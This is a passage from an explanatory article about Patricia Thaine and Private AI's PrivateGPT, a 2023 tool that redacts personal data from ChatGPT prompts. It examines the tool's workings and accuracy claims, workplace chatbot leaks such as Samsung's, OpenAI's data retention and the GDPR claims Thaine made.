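# Patricia Thaine and PrivateGPT, Private AI's privacy layer for ChatGPT

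## What was PrivateGPT, and what led to its launch in May 2023?

PrivateGPT was software that removed personal data from a message to ChatGPT before the message reached OpenAI, the chatbot's developer, and put the data back into the answer. Private AI, a privacy software company in Toronto, launched it on 1 May 2023. Patricia Thaine, Private AI's co-founder and at the time its chief executive, offered it to employers as an alternative to banning ChatGPT at work, which several large companies had already done.

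Personal data is information about an identified or identifiable person, such as a name, a phone number or a diagnosis. Private AI and the American press mostly call it "personally identifiable information", or PII. A prompt is the text a user sends to a chatbot. If an employee asks ChatGPT to draft a reply to a complaint from a customer named Maria Lopez, PrivateGPT redacts the name in the prompt, replacing it with a placeholder such as [NAME_1]. ChatGPT drafts a letter to [NAME_1], and PrivateGPT restores "Maria Lopez" before the employee sees the draft. OpenAI never receives the name, provided the software recognises it as a name.

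### What happened to a prompt in spring 2023

When someone typed a question into the ChatGPT website in spring 2023, the text went to OpenAI's servers, where a large language model (a program trained on vast amounts of text to predict the next word) generated the reply. OpenAI then kept the conversation, which users could reopen later, so anything an employee had pasted in was stored on another company's machines. OpenAI warned in its user guide that it could not delete specific prompts and asked people not to share anything sensitive, according to Dark Reading's *Samsung Engineers Feed Sensitive Data to ChatGPT, Sparking Workplace AI Warnings*.

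OpenAI could also use the conversation to train its models. *Joint Investigation of OpenAI OpCo, LLC* (2026), by four Canadian privacy regulators including the Office of the Information and Privacy Commissioner of Alberta, gives the fullest account of how this worked. OpenAI told the regulators that it had used a subset of users' chats for fine-tuning. This is the second stage of training, in which a model that already handles language in general learns to give more useful and less harmful answers. OpenAI said it first detached the chats from user accounts and ran them through another company's filter, which removed certain kinds of identifying details. Human trainers might still read some of the chats. The regulators could not verify much of this because OpenAI refused them access to its systems.

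OpenAI redacted some information itself, but only after receiving the text, and the regulators did not think this was enough. According to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Overview of the Joint Investigation of OpenAI OpCo, LLC* (2026), they accepted that training on chats served a legitimate need, but the federal, Alberta and British Columbia offices held that OpenAI should have asked for express consent. Those offices reasoned that the filter could not reliably keep sensitive details out and that many users probably did not know their chats might be used for training.

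OpenAI trained its models on ChatGPT conversations by default. When ChatGPT came out in November 2022, users who objected had to write to OpenAI's support service. OpenAI introduced an online form in February 2023. It did not add a setting to turn training off until 25 April, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Will Let Users Decide Whether AI Will Train on Their Data* (2023). Even when users turned training off, OpenAI kept their chats for 30 days so that it could check them for abuse if necessary, according to OpenAI's *New ways to manage your data in ChatGPT*. For companies that connected their own software to its models through its programming interface (API), OpenAI did not train on their data unless they agreed, but it also stored the data for 30 days by default, Cybersecurity Dive reported.

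An employer therefore had two worries. A model trained on personal data might later reproduce it for a stranger, and a stored copy might leak even if no one trained on it. Thaine drew this distinction in an interview published the day after the launch, in IT Business' *Private AI says its new offering allows firms to safely leverage ChatGPT*. She regarded the training problem as solved for customers who told OpenAI not to use their data, but the stored copy remained a risk. Her remedy was to send less personal data in the first place.

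### Thaine and Private AI

Thaine came to the problem through research on language. MIT Technology Review's speaker profile, *Patricia Thaine*, describes her as a doctoral candidate in computer science at the University of Toronto, on leave, researching privacy-preserving natural language processing, or ways for computers to analyse text without exposing the people in it. Within that field, she focused on applied cryptography and the risk of re-identification, which means working out who a person is from a text after the obvious identifiers have been removed. She has also studied how computers might help decipher lost languages, and her earlier research and software work included time at the Public Health Agency of Canada.

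Founders from the University of Toronto started Private AI in 2019. Its backers included M12, Microsoft's venture fund, and the Business Development Bank of Canada (BDC), which led an investment round in November 2022. Microsoft had also been OpenAI's strategic partner since 2019, so it backed both the maker of ChatGPT and a company whose product was sold on the idea that businesses should not trust ChatGPT with personal data. The two investments were compatible because a tool that persuades a bank to unblock ChatGPT also benefits Microsoft as OpenAI's partner.

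By 2023 Private AI already had customers for software that finds and removes personal data in text, which probably explains how it could build PrivateGPT so fast. Thaine told IT Business that development had begun in mid-March, about six or seven weeks before the launch.

### Bans, a bug and two regulators

Thaine said she started PrivateGPT because most organisations had responded to ChatGPT by blocking it. Many companies had restricted its use by then. In January 2023, Amazon was warning staff not to upload confidential information to chatbots, according to Gordon (2023) in *Samsung threatens to fire employees if they leak data to A.I. chatbots*. In February, JPMorgan Chase, Bank of America, Citigroup, Goldman Sachs, Deutsche Bank and the telecommunications company Verizon restricted or blocked ChatGPT, according to Fortune's *Apple, Goldman Sachs, and Samsung among growing list of companies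 banning employees*.

Not all of these restrictions reflected a deliberate judgment about ChatGPT. Citigroup and Goldman Sachs blocked it through automatic controls that they apply to outside software, and a source at JPMorgan described that bank's restriction similarly. Bank of America put the chatbot on a list of unauthorised apps after US regulators had levied more than $2 billion in fines over bank staff's use of unapproved messaging services. Verizon said it feared losing control of customer data and source code, a reason closer to Thaine's concerns. Thaine's claim about "most organisations" was her impression, not a count. The companies on Fortune's list are large and many are banks, and Cybersecurity Dive reported that nearly half of the human resources managers in a Gartner survey were still working on guidance for staff in April.

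Then, on 20 March, ChatGPT itself leaked user data. OpenAI's account, *March 20 ChatGPT outage*, traces the fault to an open-source library that its servers used to fetch user information from a cache, a fast temporary store. The servers shared a pool of connections to the cache. If a request was interrupted after it was sent but before the reply arrived, the reply stayed in the connection, and the next user of that connection could receive it. Usually this produced only an error message, but occasionally the data had the right format and ChatGPT displayed it as that user's own. At 1 a.m. Pacific time, OpenAI made a server change that sharply increased the number of interrupted requests.

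Some users saw the titles of other people's chats, and possibly the first message of a new chat. The bug may also have exposed the names, email addresses, payment addresses, card types, card expiry dates and last four card digits of 1.2% of the ChatGPT Plus (paid) subscribers who were active during a nine-hour window. OpenAI believed that very few subscribers' data was shown to someone else, who would have had to open a misdirected confirmation email or visit the subscription page during those hours.

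Private AI later used this bug as the cautionary example in its launch announcement, though it fits only partly. A filter on prompts could have removed personal information from the chat titles and first messages. But most of the details on OpenAI's list were billing data, which subscribers had provided to pay for the service and which would never have passed through such a filter.

Regulators moved next. On 30 March the Italian data protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to stop processing the data of users in Italy for the time being, as Liguori and Foco (2023) record in *The Italian Data Protection Authority orders the temporary limitation*. The Garante objected that OpenAI collected personal data unlawfully, did not inform the people concerned and had no way of checking children's ages; its announcement, which Otto Schmidt's *Stop to ChatGPT by the Italian SA* (2023) reproduces,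 also mentioned the leak of 20 March. The ban was short. The Garante offered to suspend it if OpenAI met a list of demands by 30 April, and Italians had ChatGPT back at about the time PrivateGPT came out. (A fine of €15 million followed in 2024. A Rome court annulled it in March 2026, largely on a procedural point, according to PPC Land's *Italian court kills OpenAI's €15m fine and it wasn't even close*.)

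In Canada, where Private AI is based, the federal privacy commissioner opened an investigation on 4 April 2023 after a complaint that OpenAI had collected, used and disclosed personal information without consent (Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada, *OPC launches investigation into ChatGPT*, 2023). The investigation later became a joint inquiry by four Canadian regulators.

### Samsung

The best-known workplace leak of that spring happened at Samsung Electronics. The original report is by Jeong (2023), in *Concerns turned into reality... As soon as Samsung Electronics unlocks ChatGPT*, for the Korean magazine The Economist Korea. Samsung had kept ChatGPT off its networks, but on 11 March it let the staff of its chip division use it, with a notice telling them to be careful and not to enter private information. The division that makes phones and household appliances stayed blocked.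 Within 20 days Samsung had found three incidents:

- An employee who ran into an error in the program for downloading a database of measurements from chip-making equipment copied the faulty source code into ChatGPT and asked for a fix.
- A second employee entered code for identifying defective equipment and asked ChatGPT to optimise it.
- A third recorded a meeting on a smartphone, turned the recording into text with an app from the Korean company Naver, and gave ChatGPT the transcript to write up as minutes.

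Samsung responded by capping each prompt at 1,024 bytes, about a thousand characters of English, and investigating the people involved. It was also considering its own chatbot. Source code of this kind is confidential company information, but it need not contain any personal data. The meeting transcript may well have contained both.

Jeong wrote that the code had gone into OpenAI's training data. That was possible under the default settings, but OpenAI trained on only a subset of chats, and none of the reports shows that Samsung's text was in that subset. Samsung would not confirm the incidents to Jeong and did not answer questions from Cybersecurity Dive or Dark Reading, whose accounts rest on the same Korean article. But Samsung confirmed part of the story in a staff memo, acknowledging that engineers had uploaded internal source code to ChatGPT. Gurman (2023) described the memo in *Samsung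 bans employees from using AI after spotting ChatGPT data leak*, a Bloomberg story of 2 May.

The memo mainly announced a ban on using ChatGPT and similar tools, including Google's Bard and Microsoft's Bing, on Samsung's computers, tablets and phones and on its internal network. Employees who used such tools on their own devices were not to enter company information, and Samsung threatened offenders with dismissal. The company worried that text on outside servers is hard to retrieve or delete and might be shown to other users. It called the ban temporary, until it had found a secure way for staff to use generative AI.

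Gurman reports that Samsung notified staff on Monday, 1 May. In *Spooked by data leak, Samsung bans use of ChatGPT, other AI tools*, however, Kim (2023) dates the memo to Friday, 28 April, and Jo (2023), in *Samsung bans AI chatbots after leak*, reports that Samsung confirmed sending it the week before 1 May. The memo went to the phone and appliance division, which by Jeong's account had never lifted its block on ChatGPT. The chip division, where the leaks had occurred, restricted the use of such tools without banning them outright.

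Private AI started work on PrivateGPT in mid-March, when Samsung's chip engineers had only just received access to ChatGPT and nobody had reported a leak. PrivateGPT was therefore not a response to these events, even though its launch and the news of the ban came within a day of each other. By 1 May the leaks had been public for a month, but Private AI did not mention Samsung in its announcement.

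### What Private AI launched

In its announcement, *Introducing PrivateGPT* (2023), Private AI promised to redact more than 50 types of personal data, including health and payment card details, in 49 languages. Users could switch each type on or off, which matters because ChatGPT sometimes needs details that a filter would remove. For example, it can hardly recommend a restaurant near a customer's office if it receives only a placeholder for the city. Users could also turn the privacy mode off entirely for prompts that contained nothing sensitive.

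The software was to run in the customer's own computing environment, so that personal data would reach no outside party, "not even Private AI". This was perhaps the most important promise in the announcement, because the company's concern was text on other people's servers. The promise presumably did not hold for the free demo, the only version open to the public on launch day, which Private AI offered through its own website.

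Private AI claimed "unparalleled accuracy" for its detection technology but gave no figures in the announcement. It also told companies they could "rest assured" that they would remain compliant with data protection rules. It quoted two people from outside the company: Sunil Rao, the head of Tribble, a business software firm that had recently become a partner, and Priyanka Mitra of M12, one of Private AI's investors. Rao praised Private AI's technology in general but did not mention PrivateGPT.

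Private AI had not published a price either. Thaine told IT Business that the company was not ready to discuss one and would not give a date for a paid subscription, though it was negotiating with several large, unnamed corporations in North America and Europe. She planned to extend the product beyond ChatGPT to models from Cohere and Anthropic and to open-source ones such as Dolly, from the software company Databricks. OpenAI was also planning a product for corporate customers. When it introduced the new privacy switch in April, it announced ChatGPT Business, a subscription for companies whose data it would not use for training by default, due in the coming months.

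## How does PrivateGPT remove and restore personal data, and how much does it miss?

PrivateGPT redacts prompts and restores answers in a container, a self-contained software package that customers install on their own machines. *SurrogateShield* (2026) points out that Amazon's and Google's detection services have to receive the text they are meant to protect. PrivateGPT's free demo, however, used a container that Private AI hosted, according to the company's *What is PrivateGPT?*, so unredacted prompts did reach Private AI.

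### One prompt, step by step

The procedure below follows Limina's *LLM Prompt Redaction*, a guide for developers (Limina is Private AI's current name). Suppose a customer-service agent at a furniture shop wants to answer the complaint from Maria Lopez and types:

> Write a short apology to Maria Lopez, customer account 4471902. The sofa we promised for 3 May never reached 18 Alder Road, Leeds. Offer a new delivery on Friday.

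The shop's program sends this text to the container, which looks for personal data and labels each item by type. It should find four items here, going by the definitions in Limina's *Supported Entity Types*. "Friday" stays, because the software does not flag a weekday without a calendar date. The container then returns the redacted text and a table that links each placeholder to its original:

| Placeholder | Original |
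|---|---|
| [NAME_1] | Maria Lopez |
| [ACCOUNT_NUMBER_1] | 4471902 |
| [DATE_1] | 3 May |
| [LOCATION_ADDRESS_1] | 18 Alder Road, Leeds |

The program keeps the table and sends OpenAI only the redacted text:

> Write a short apology to [NAME_1], customer account [ACCOUNT_NUMBER_1]. The sofa we promised for [DATE_1] never reached [LOCATION_ADDRESS_1]. Offer a new delivery on Friday.

Each placeholder shows what kind of data it replaces, so ChatGPT can still write sensible sentences around it. It might answer: "Dear [NAME_1], we are sorry that your sofa did not reach [LOCATION_ADDRESS_1] on [DATE_1]. We would like to deliver it this Friday." The program sends this answer and the table back to the container in a second call, named "reidentify" in the documentation. The container puts the original data back, and the agent reads a letter to Maria Lopez. ChatGPT's answer did not include the placeholder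 for the account number, so that row of the table goes unused.

Developers can also set the container to withhold some data at this last step, though by default it restores everything. One option in Limina's *Reidentify Text* replaces account numbers, passwords and passport numbers with rows of # signs and shows only the last quarter of a card number.

The chat version does all this without programming and shows the redacted prompt under the original, so users can check what they are sending. It sends prompts to Microsoft's Azure service, which runs OpenAI's models, rather than directly to OpenAI. Microsoft did not train models on the prompts but stored them for 30 days to check for abuse, according to Private AI's *UI Basic Use*. The same guide lists an expected delay of 10 to 15 seconds before each response, although Private AI had promised on its product page, *Mitigate ChatGPT Privacy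 Concerns with PrivateGPT*, that "the user won't notice it's there".

### When ChatGPT needs the hidden fact

ChatGPT can write an apology without knowing who will receive it. But if the agent adds, "If the sofa is more than 30 days late, offer a refund," ChatGPT can't count the days because it sees only [DATE_1] in place of the date.

Private AI documented several such cases in *Redact Entities Selectively*. In one, a user asked for a translation into Spanish, and the software redacted the word "Spanish" because a person's language can be personal data. ChatGPT translated the text into French. In another, a user asked for an email in the style of a lawyer, and the software redacted "lawyer" as an occupation.

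The remedy is to turn off redaction for the type of data that ChatGPT needs, but this can be fiddly. If a user turns it off for addresses, the software still redacts the same text as a location, and after that as a city, a state and a postcode. Turning off redaction also reduces privacy, because ChatGPT then receives the real address.

*Prϵϵmpt* (Roy Chowdhury, Glukhov and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes more exactly between tasks whose answers don't depend on the hidden value, like the apology, and tasks whose answers stay correct after a small change to it. For example, if Adam earns $80,000 and Bob earns $60,000, a chatbot can still work out who earns more if software shifts both salaries slightly, but not if the software replaces them with bare placeholders.

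### When the answer comes back wrong

Restoring depends on ChatGPT returning the placeholders intact. If it writes "Dear [CUSTOMER_NAME]" instead of "Dear [NAME_1]", a simple replacement finds no matching entry in the table and leaves the letter without a name. Chatbots handle placeholders differently, so to improve the result, Limina lets developers specify which one produced the answer. Limina gives no figure for how often restoring fails. *PromptGraph* (Gu, Wan and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar system that leaves any rewritten or invented placeholder unrestored, because a wrong guess could put one person's data where another's belongs.

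An intact placeholder can also stand for the wrong thing. Private AI's *A Note on Entity-Linking* describes a letter involving an organisation called Sun Care Health. When the user later called the organisation "SCH", the software treated the abbreviation as a new name and gave it its own placeholder. ChatGPT connected that placeholder with the letter's recipient, so the letter had the wrong contact details for both parties. This is arguably worse than a missing name, because the letter looks finished.

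Shortened names, typos and titles cause the same trouble. By default, the software links two mentions only if they are spelled almost identically, so it treats "John A. Smith" and "Mr Smith" as two people. Since version 4.0, developers have been able to link such variants with a neural network, according to Limina's *Customizing Redaction*. The network handles only names and organisations in English, and Limina advises against using it for texts of more than a few hundred words.

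### Why fixed patterns are not enough

The simplest detector is a list of patterns, such as "sixteen digits in a row" for a payment card. Private AI explained in a 2023 white paper that patterns can fail when the meaning of a word or number depends on context. Paris may be a city or a customer's name, and June may be a month or a colleague's name. If a caller reads out a card number four digits at a time and the agent speaks in between, the transcript won't have sixteen digits in a row. Private AI therefore uses machine-learning models that classify each word using the words around it. For example, four digits after a question about a card are probably part of a card number.

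Independent tests support this reasoning for messy text, though patterns work well on data with a fixed format. Presidio, a free Microsoft tool, combines patterns with a model that recognises names. In *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026), a test on 1,773 hand-annotated documents, Presidio flagged 97% of those containing a US Social Security number. Google's service flagged 93%, Amazon's 77% and Microsoft's paid Azure service 70%. But according to *REDACT* (2026), Presidio found 7% of the most sensitive personal data in a multilingual test, against 74% for OpenAI's large language model GPT-4.1 and 77% for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6. Presidio found 2% of identifiers that appeared only in part.

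In *Unmasking the Reality of PII Masking Models*, Singh and Narayanan (2025) tested Presidio and two other free detectors on about 17,000 short texts that each contained personal data. In 28% of the results, the detector found no personal data. The texts were deliberately hard, with misspellings, several languages and ambiguous wording, so the failure rate on ordinary office prompts may be lower.

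### What "99.5%+ accuracy" means

Private AI advertised "99.5%+ Accuracy" on the product page. According to a note, the company divided the number of words of personal data its software missed by the total number of words in the test. The internal test set contained 268,000 words from more than 50 sources, including emails and call transcripts.

Most words in most texts are not personal data, and the software gets credit for all of them. What a customer needs to know is how much of the personal data gets through:

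share of personal data missed = (1 − accuracy) ÷ share of words that are personal data

Private AI did not give the share of personal data in its test set. If it was 5%, which is only an assumption, an accuracy of 99.5% means that the software missed 0.005 ÷ 0.05, or 10%, of the personal data. In the test set this would be 1,340 words out of 13,400. A tool that redacted nothing would score 95%. The result depends heavily on the assumption:

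| Share of words that are personal data | Personal data missed at 99.5% accuracy | Accuracy of a tool that redacts nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 25% | 98% |
| 5% | 10% | 95% |
| 10% | 5% | 90% |
| 20% | 2.5% | 80% |

The measure also ignores needless redaction, so a tool that blacked out every word would score 100%. Private AI later acknowledged the main problem in *How to Properly Benchmark PII Detection Solutions* (2025), writing that a miss rate based on all words "hides the true performance of the model" and that the share of personal data missed is more informative.

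The only outside review is by Armilla AI, a company that assesses and insures AI products, which Private AI hired in 2024 to examine its detection model. Graciano (2024), in *Independent Review Certifies Private AI's PII Identification Model as Secure and Reliable*, a post on Private AI's blog, reports that the model missed less than 1% in a test of 109,000 words, but this is again a percentage of all words, not of the personal data. If 5% of those words were personal data, the model could have missed up to a fifth of it. Armilla AI's *Private AI's PII Redaction Model* (2024) gives no figures, but says that the reviewers used their own and other external data as well as Private AI's, and that the model missed very few direct identifiers such as email addresses. Armilla also attached a warranty that pays Private AI's customers if the model underperforms. The insurers backing it were willing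 to risk money on the model, but customers still cannot tell from this how much personal data it misses.

### How Private AI compares itself with its rivals

In the 2023 white paper, Private AI compared its software with five other tools, including Presidio and services from Amazon and Google, and reported the best results for its own. The test set had only 3,000 words of informal conversation about health. Each sample was between 120 and 512 words long, so there were at most 25 samples and perhaps as few as six. Private AI tested the August 2021 versions of the rival cloud services, which were well over a year old when the white paper came out. The test covered 12 types of data but not card numbers, which the paper uses to show how hard detection is.

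Private AI's later comparison is more useful because it measures the share of personal data items that each tool missed. In *The Specialization Gap*, Thaine (2025) reports that the company's software missed between 0.2% and 7%, depending on the kind of text, while general-purpose tools missed between 13.8% and 46.5%. The test set contained about 45,000 words of English, and people had checked the annotations at least three times. Thaine published the results in October 2025 but had last run the comparison in October 2024.

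Each comparison covered only the types of data that both tools support. This was fair to the rivals, but it means the results do not measure how well Private AI detects the types that only it offers, although its 50-odd types are one of its selling points. The company also chose the texts, decided what counted as personal data and trained its model by its own definitions, which probably favored its product. Only customers and "serious prospects" can get the test data.

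Only some of the independent figures for Social Security numbers fall within Thaine's range for the rivals. Azure missed 30% of the documents and Amazon 23%, both well within the range, but Google missed 7% and Presidio 3%. These figures cover a single type of data with a fixed format, on which general tools should do best. There is no comparable independent figure for Private AI.

Even at a low miss rate, some personal data is likely to get through if the software processes enough of it. Suppose a case file contains 50 items of personal data and the software misses each one independently with probability *m*. The chance that at least one gets through is 1 − (1 − *m*)^50. At Thaine's best rate of 0.2%, this is about 10%. At 7%, it is about 97%, and three or four items get through on average. Even at the best rate, an office that sends 1,000 items a week would leak at least one in about 86%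 of weeks.

In practice, misses are not independent, since software that fails to recognise an unusual surname will probably miss it every time it appears. Clean files are therefore more common than the formula suggests, but the files that do leak contain more misses. Either way, Private AI's *PrivateGPT User Guide* overstates the protection when it says that no sensitive personal data leaves the user's network. The filter does greatly reduce the amount that leaves. At a miss rate of 7%, it holds back 46 or 47 of the 50 items, all of which would be sent without it.

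### What perfect redaction leaves behind

Even if a detector caught every name and number, the remaining text could still identify someone through quasi-identifiers, which are details that point to a person only in combination. *Conformal Privacy Auditing* (2026) gives the example of a 37-year-old female nephrologist (kidney specialist) in Brisbane. PrivateGPT redacts ages, genders, occupations and cities by default, so it should hide all four details, but these are the kind of details that users let through when ChatGPT needs them.

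Other identifying clues fit no category. In *AgentDoxx*, Wen and Li (2026) tested how well AI models with web search can name the person behind an anonymised interview. They generated 822 interviews based on real people who had introduced themselves on Reddit, and removed names and other direct identifiers. To test further redaction, they chose 143 interviews in which at least one of 12 model set-ups had identified the person. On average, the set-ups named the right person 75.1% of the time. After Presidio masked the remaining names, places and similar items, the average fell to 62.0%, and at least one set-up still identified the person in 85.3% of the interviews.

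Presidio had changed only 0.42% of the characters. The attackers identified people mostly from ordinary wording, such as a description of a job together with a project and a time period. When Wen and Li trained a small model to find the passages the attackers had relied on, and redacted those, the attackers' average success rate fell to 35.1%.

These rates do not apply directly to PrivateGPT. Wen and Li selected interviews that were already identifiable, about people with a public presence online. A request for an apology about a late sofa gives an attacker much less identifying information than a long interview, though a medical history or a personnel complaint might give as much. PrivateGPT would also redact more than Presidio did, but nobody has measured how much this would help. Neither Wen and Li nor the other independent researchers cited here tested Private AI's own models.

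Gu and colleagues studied prompts directly. One method they tested, HaS, works much like PrivateGPT. It hides names and other items on the user's machine and restores them in the answer. A simulated attacker used the text that remained visible to recover the exact hidden value in 28% to 30% of cases and infer its type or meaning in about 71%. Their own system also hides revealing context and cut these rates to about 5% and 35%. It uses neutral placeholders such as [P1]. PrivateGPT's placeholders show the type of data hidden, which helps ChatGPT write a good answer but also lets anyone who reads the prompt see that it contained, say, an account number.

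Hiding more context can make answers worse. When Gu and colleagues removed the part of their system that spares useful context, the attacker inferred the type or meaning of hidden data in only 24% of cases. But Llama 3.1 8B, a small language model from Meta, then answered 11.7% of medical exam questions correctly, down from 24.8%. Its score for summarising conversations fell from 0.149 to 0.057, while its score for writing code hardly changed. Gu and colleagues did not report how the model did on unredacted prompts, so the full effect of redaction is unknown. The exam is multiple choice, and 24.8% is about what guessing among four options would score, so a stronger model might lose more or less than this one did.

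## What did Thaine argue about employees and chatbots, and does the argument hold?

Thaine made her case for redaction in two interviews in 2023, one with IT Business and one that appeared as Help Net Security's *ChatGPT and data protection laws*. Put together, it runs as follows:

- Chatbots are useful at work. Thaine's example was customer service, where ChatGPT can draft a personal reply within seconds.
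- A company that blocks ChatGPT gives up this benefit.
- A company that sends personal data to OpenAI loses control over how OpenAI stores and uses it.
- Even if OpenAI promises not to train on the data, a breach can expose it for as long as OpenAI stores it.
- Companies should therefore let employees use chatbots, but send as little personal data as possible.

This alone doesn't refute the case for a ban, because a company that blocks ChatGPT loses the benefit but protects its data. But Private AI said on its product page *Unlock the Power of LLMs While Protecting Your Confidential Company Information* that employees who have no safe alternative may use ChatGPT anyway, without their employer's knowledge. In that case, the company loses the benefit without protecting its data. Private AI gave no figures on how often this happens.

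Samsung's experience is weak evidence that blocking works. The three known leaks came within 20 days of the chip division lifting its block, and none came from the division that stayed blocked. But Samsung would have had more trouble detecting leaks from employees' own phones. It's clearer that the notice telling chip staff to be careful was not enough, which is a reason to use some technical barrier rather than rely on instructions alone.

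### What redaction would have done at Samsung

Thaine did not mention Samsung in either interview, but she warned Help Net Security that employees might upload sensitive code and that ChatGPT might later include it in its answers. But her advice was mostly about customers. She recommended training staff, getting customers' consent, removing personal data from prompts and keeping data protection policies up to date, and of these only training would have helped with code.

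Two of the three Samsung leaks were source code. If a programmer had left a comment such as "fixed by Anna Park, 9 March" in the file, PrivateGPT would have replaced the name and the date and sent the rest of the program to OpenAI. A stricter filter could not have solved the problem, because ChatGPT had to read the code to repair it. Sending less data works for an apology about a late sofa, but not when the employee needs help with the secret itself.

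Redaction would have been more useful for the meeting transcript, because it could have hidden the names of the people and companies mentioned and restored them in the finished minutes. But if the participants discussed an unreleased chip, its design would have stayed in the text.

### Private AI's answer on company secrets

Private AI claimed on the product page that its software also protects confidential company information. It wrote that removing company names, addresses, dates and similar details makes a document "non-material" and that "there's no risk of disclosure", because outsiders can no longer infer the details.

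"Material" is a term from securities trading. *How to Protect Confidential Corporate Information in the ChatGPT Era* (Gardhouse, 2024), a post on Private AI's blog, defines material non-public information as inside knowledge that could move a company's share price if it came out. Private AI has a point about this kind of secret. Removing the names and date turns "Alder Foods will buy Brook Dairies in June", which is valuable to a trader, into "[ORGANIZATION_1] will buy [ORGANIZATION_2] in [DATE_1]", which is nearly worthless. OpenAI would still know which customer had sent the prompt, but Private AI offered to disguise that too.

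Even here, "no risk" is an overstatement. When Gu and colleagues tested a similar system, a simulated attacker recovered more than a quarter of the hidden values from the surrounding text. The claim doesn't hold for source code at all, because a competitor can use a good algorithm just as well without knowing who wrote it.

Such leaks are worth worrying about because, as Gardhouse points out, the law offers companies little help afterwards. Copyright protects the text of a program but not the ideas in it. Trade secret law protects only information that a company has taken active steps to keep secret. In most jurisdictions, the company has a trade secret claim against a recipient such as OpenAI only if the recipient knew, or had reason to know, that the information was confidential. But Gardhouse doubts that data minimisation, the principle at the centre of Thaine's argument, can be applied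 to trade secrets, where protection is often "all or nothing". She nevertheless ends by recommending Private AI's redaction software.

By then the company was extending that software beyond personal data. In November 2024, *Navigating the New Frontier of Data Privacy* (Graciano, 2024) announced an early-access release, version 4.0alpha, that detects confidential company information such as client names, financial figures and customers' logos in images. Customers can also define what counts as confidential. This version might have removed more from Samsung's transcript, but Graciano gives no detection rates and doesn't include source code among her examples. A customer could perhaps add source code, but ChatGPT would then receive a placeholder instead of the code and couldn't debug it.

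Samsung considered building its own chatbot instead, which would have kept the code in-house. In The Shifting Privacy Left Podcast's *Privacy-preserving Machine Learning and NLP*, recorded around the start of 2024, Thaine said companies are wrong to think that running a model on their own machines is enough to protect privacy. Companies normally fine-tune such a model on their own data, she said, and the model then needs the same access controls as the data. Otherwise an employee who isn't allowed to open the personnel files could get their contents from the chatbot. This is a good objection to careless fine-tuning, but it doesn't apply to a company that runs a model without training it on internal data. For Samsung's engineers, that would have been a better remedy than redaction.

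### The chats that OpenAI had to keep

Thaine's warning about stored data has held up better, although OpenAI's terms for business customers, set out in *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025), now address much of it. The defaults for API customers are the same as in 2023: OpenAI does not train on their data and deletes it after 30 days. But for customers with a "zero data retention" agreement, OpenAI does not log prompts or answers, so there is no stored copy for an intruder to steal.

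In 2025, however, a court made OpenAI keep chats that it had promised to delete. The New York Times and other news publishers were suing OpenAI for copyright infringement and wanted it to preserve its records of ChatGPT's output. In January, the US magistrate judge refused to issue a blanket order, but asked whether OpenAI could set aside or anonymise the chats that users wanted deleted. OpenAI objected that users had asked for deletion and that many privacy laws provided for it. On 13 May, Wang (2025), in *In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation*, noted that OpenAI had still not said whether it would take such steps and ordered it to preserve all output logs that it would otherwise delete, even if a user or a privacy law required their deletion.

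The order covered the Free, Plus, Pro and Team versions of ChatGPT, and API customers without a zero data retention agreement. It did not cover ChatGPT Enterprise, which is for large companies, or ChatGPT Edu, which is for universities. OpenAI said it kept the chats in a separate system that only a small legal and security team could access.

OpenAI's duty to preserve new chats ended on 26 September 2025, after the two sides reached an agreement. MLex (2025) reports in *OpenAI freed from US chat-preservation order in discovery deal with news outlets* that OpenAI still had to keep what it had already stored, except data from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK. Willison (2025) notes in *OpenAI no longer has to preserve all of its ChatGPT data* that it also had to keep preserving data from certain accounts that the New York Times had flagged. In October, OpenAI said it still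 held a limited set of user data from April to September.

This supports Thaine's broader point that a company loses control of data it sends to someone else, although none of it was a breach and she had not predicted a court order. A shop that used the ordinary API that summer could not have made OpenAI delete Maria Lopez's address on time. With PrivateGPT, the stored prompt would have contained [LOCATION_ADDRESS_1] instead, as long as the software had recognised the address.

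The order's exemptions matter just as much, because large companies, the customers Private AI was negotiating with in 2023, could avoid the order by choosing Enterprise or zero data retention. Neither was an obvious option when Thaine gave her first interview, since OpenAI had only just announced a business subscription. For a company with a good contract today, redaction still protects against mistakes and intrusions at OpenAI while the model is processing the prompt, but this is a smaller benefit than the one Thaine described.

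### Does the GDPR require consent?

Thaine's legal claims are the weakest part of her case. She told IT Business that the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, requires consent "for all uses" of personal data. She made the same claim to Help Net Security. It is wrong. Article 6 of the GDPR lists six legal bases for using personal data, and an organisation needs only one:

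- the person's consent
- a contract with the person
- a legal obligation
- someone's vital interests, such as saving a life
- a task in the public interest
- the organisation's legitimate interests, unless the person's own interests and rights outweigh them

Private AI's blog later corrected the claim, without mentioning Thaine. Gardhouse (2024), in *Is Consent Required for Processing Personal Data via LLMs?*, writes that consent is "only one of the legal bases" and gives examples that don't rely on it. A travel site may be able to rely on its contract with the customer when a chatbot takes a booking, and a bank may be able to rely on its legal duties when it uses a language model to look for fraud. Similarly, the furniture shop probably doesn't need Maria Lopez's consent to use ChatGPT to help answer her complaint, because it could rely on its contract with her or on its legitimate interest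 in dealing with complaints.

The rules are stricter for sensitive data, such as health details and political opinions. Legitimate interests alone do not justify processing it. Consent is often the most practical choice, but Article 9 allows nine other grounds.

The mistake made redaction look more necessary than it was. If every use required consent, a shop that wanted to use ChatGPT would have to ask each customer first or remove their data. But Thaine was right that the GDPR requires data minimisation. If ChatGPT can write the apology without the customer's address, the shop should have a good reason for including the address.

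Thaine also misdescribed the GDPR to Help Net Security. She said that it requires pseudonymisation wherever possible, but the law names pseudonymisation as one suitable safeguard among several. She said that the law protects EU citizens anywhere in the world, but it applies to organisations established in the EU, and to those elsewhere that offer goods or services to people in the EU or monitor their behaviour there. Whether it applies does not depend on a person's citizenship.

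Thaine listed other data protection laws from which ChatGPT is "not exempt", but two of them were not laws. The Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS) is a standard that the card industry wrote and enforces through contracts. Canada's Consumer Privacy Protection Act was a bill that lapsed in January 2025, when the parliamentary session ended. She also listed HIPAA, a US health privacy law that applies to health providers, insurers and their contractors, not to employers in general.

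### Is a redacted prompt still personal data?

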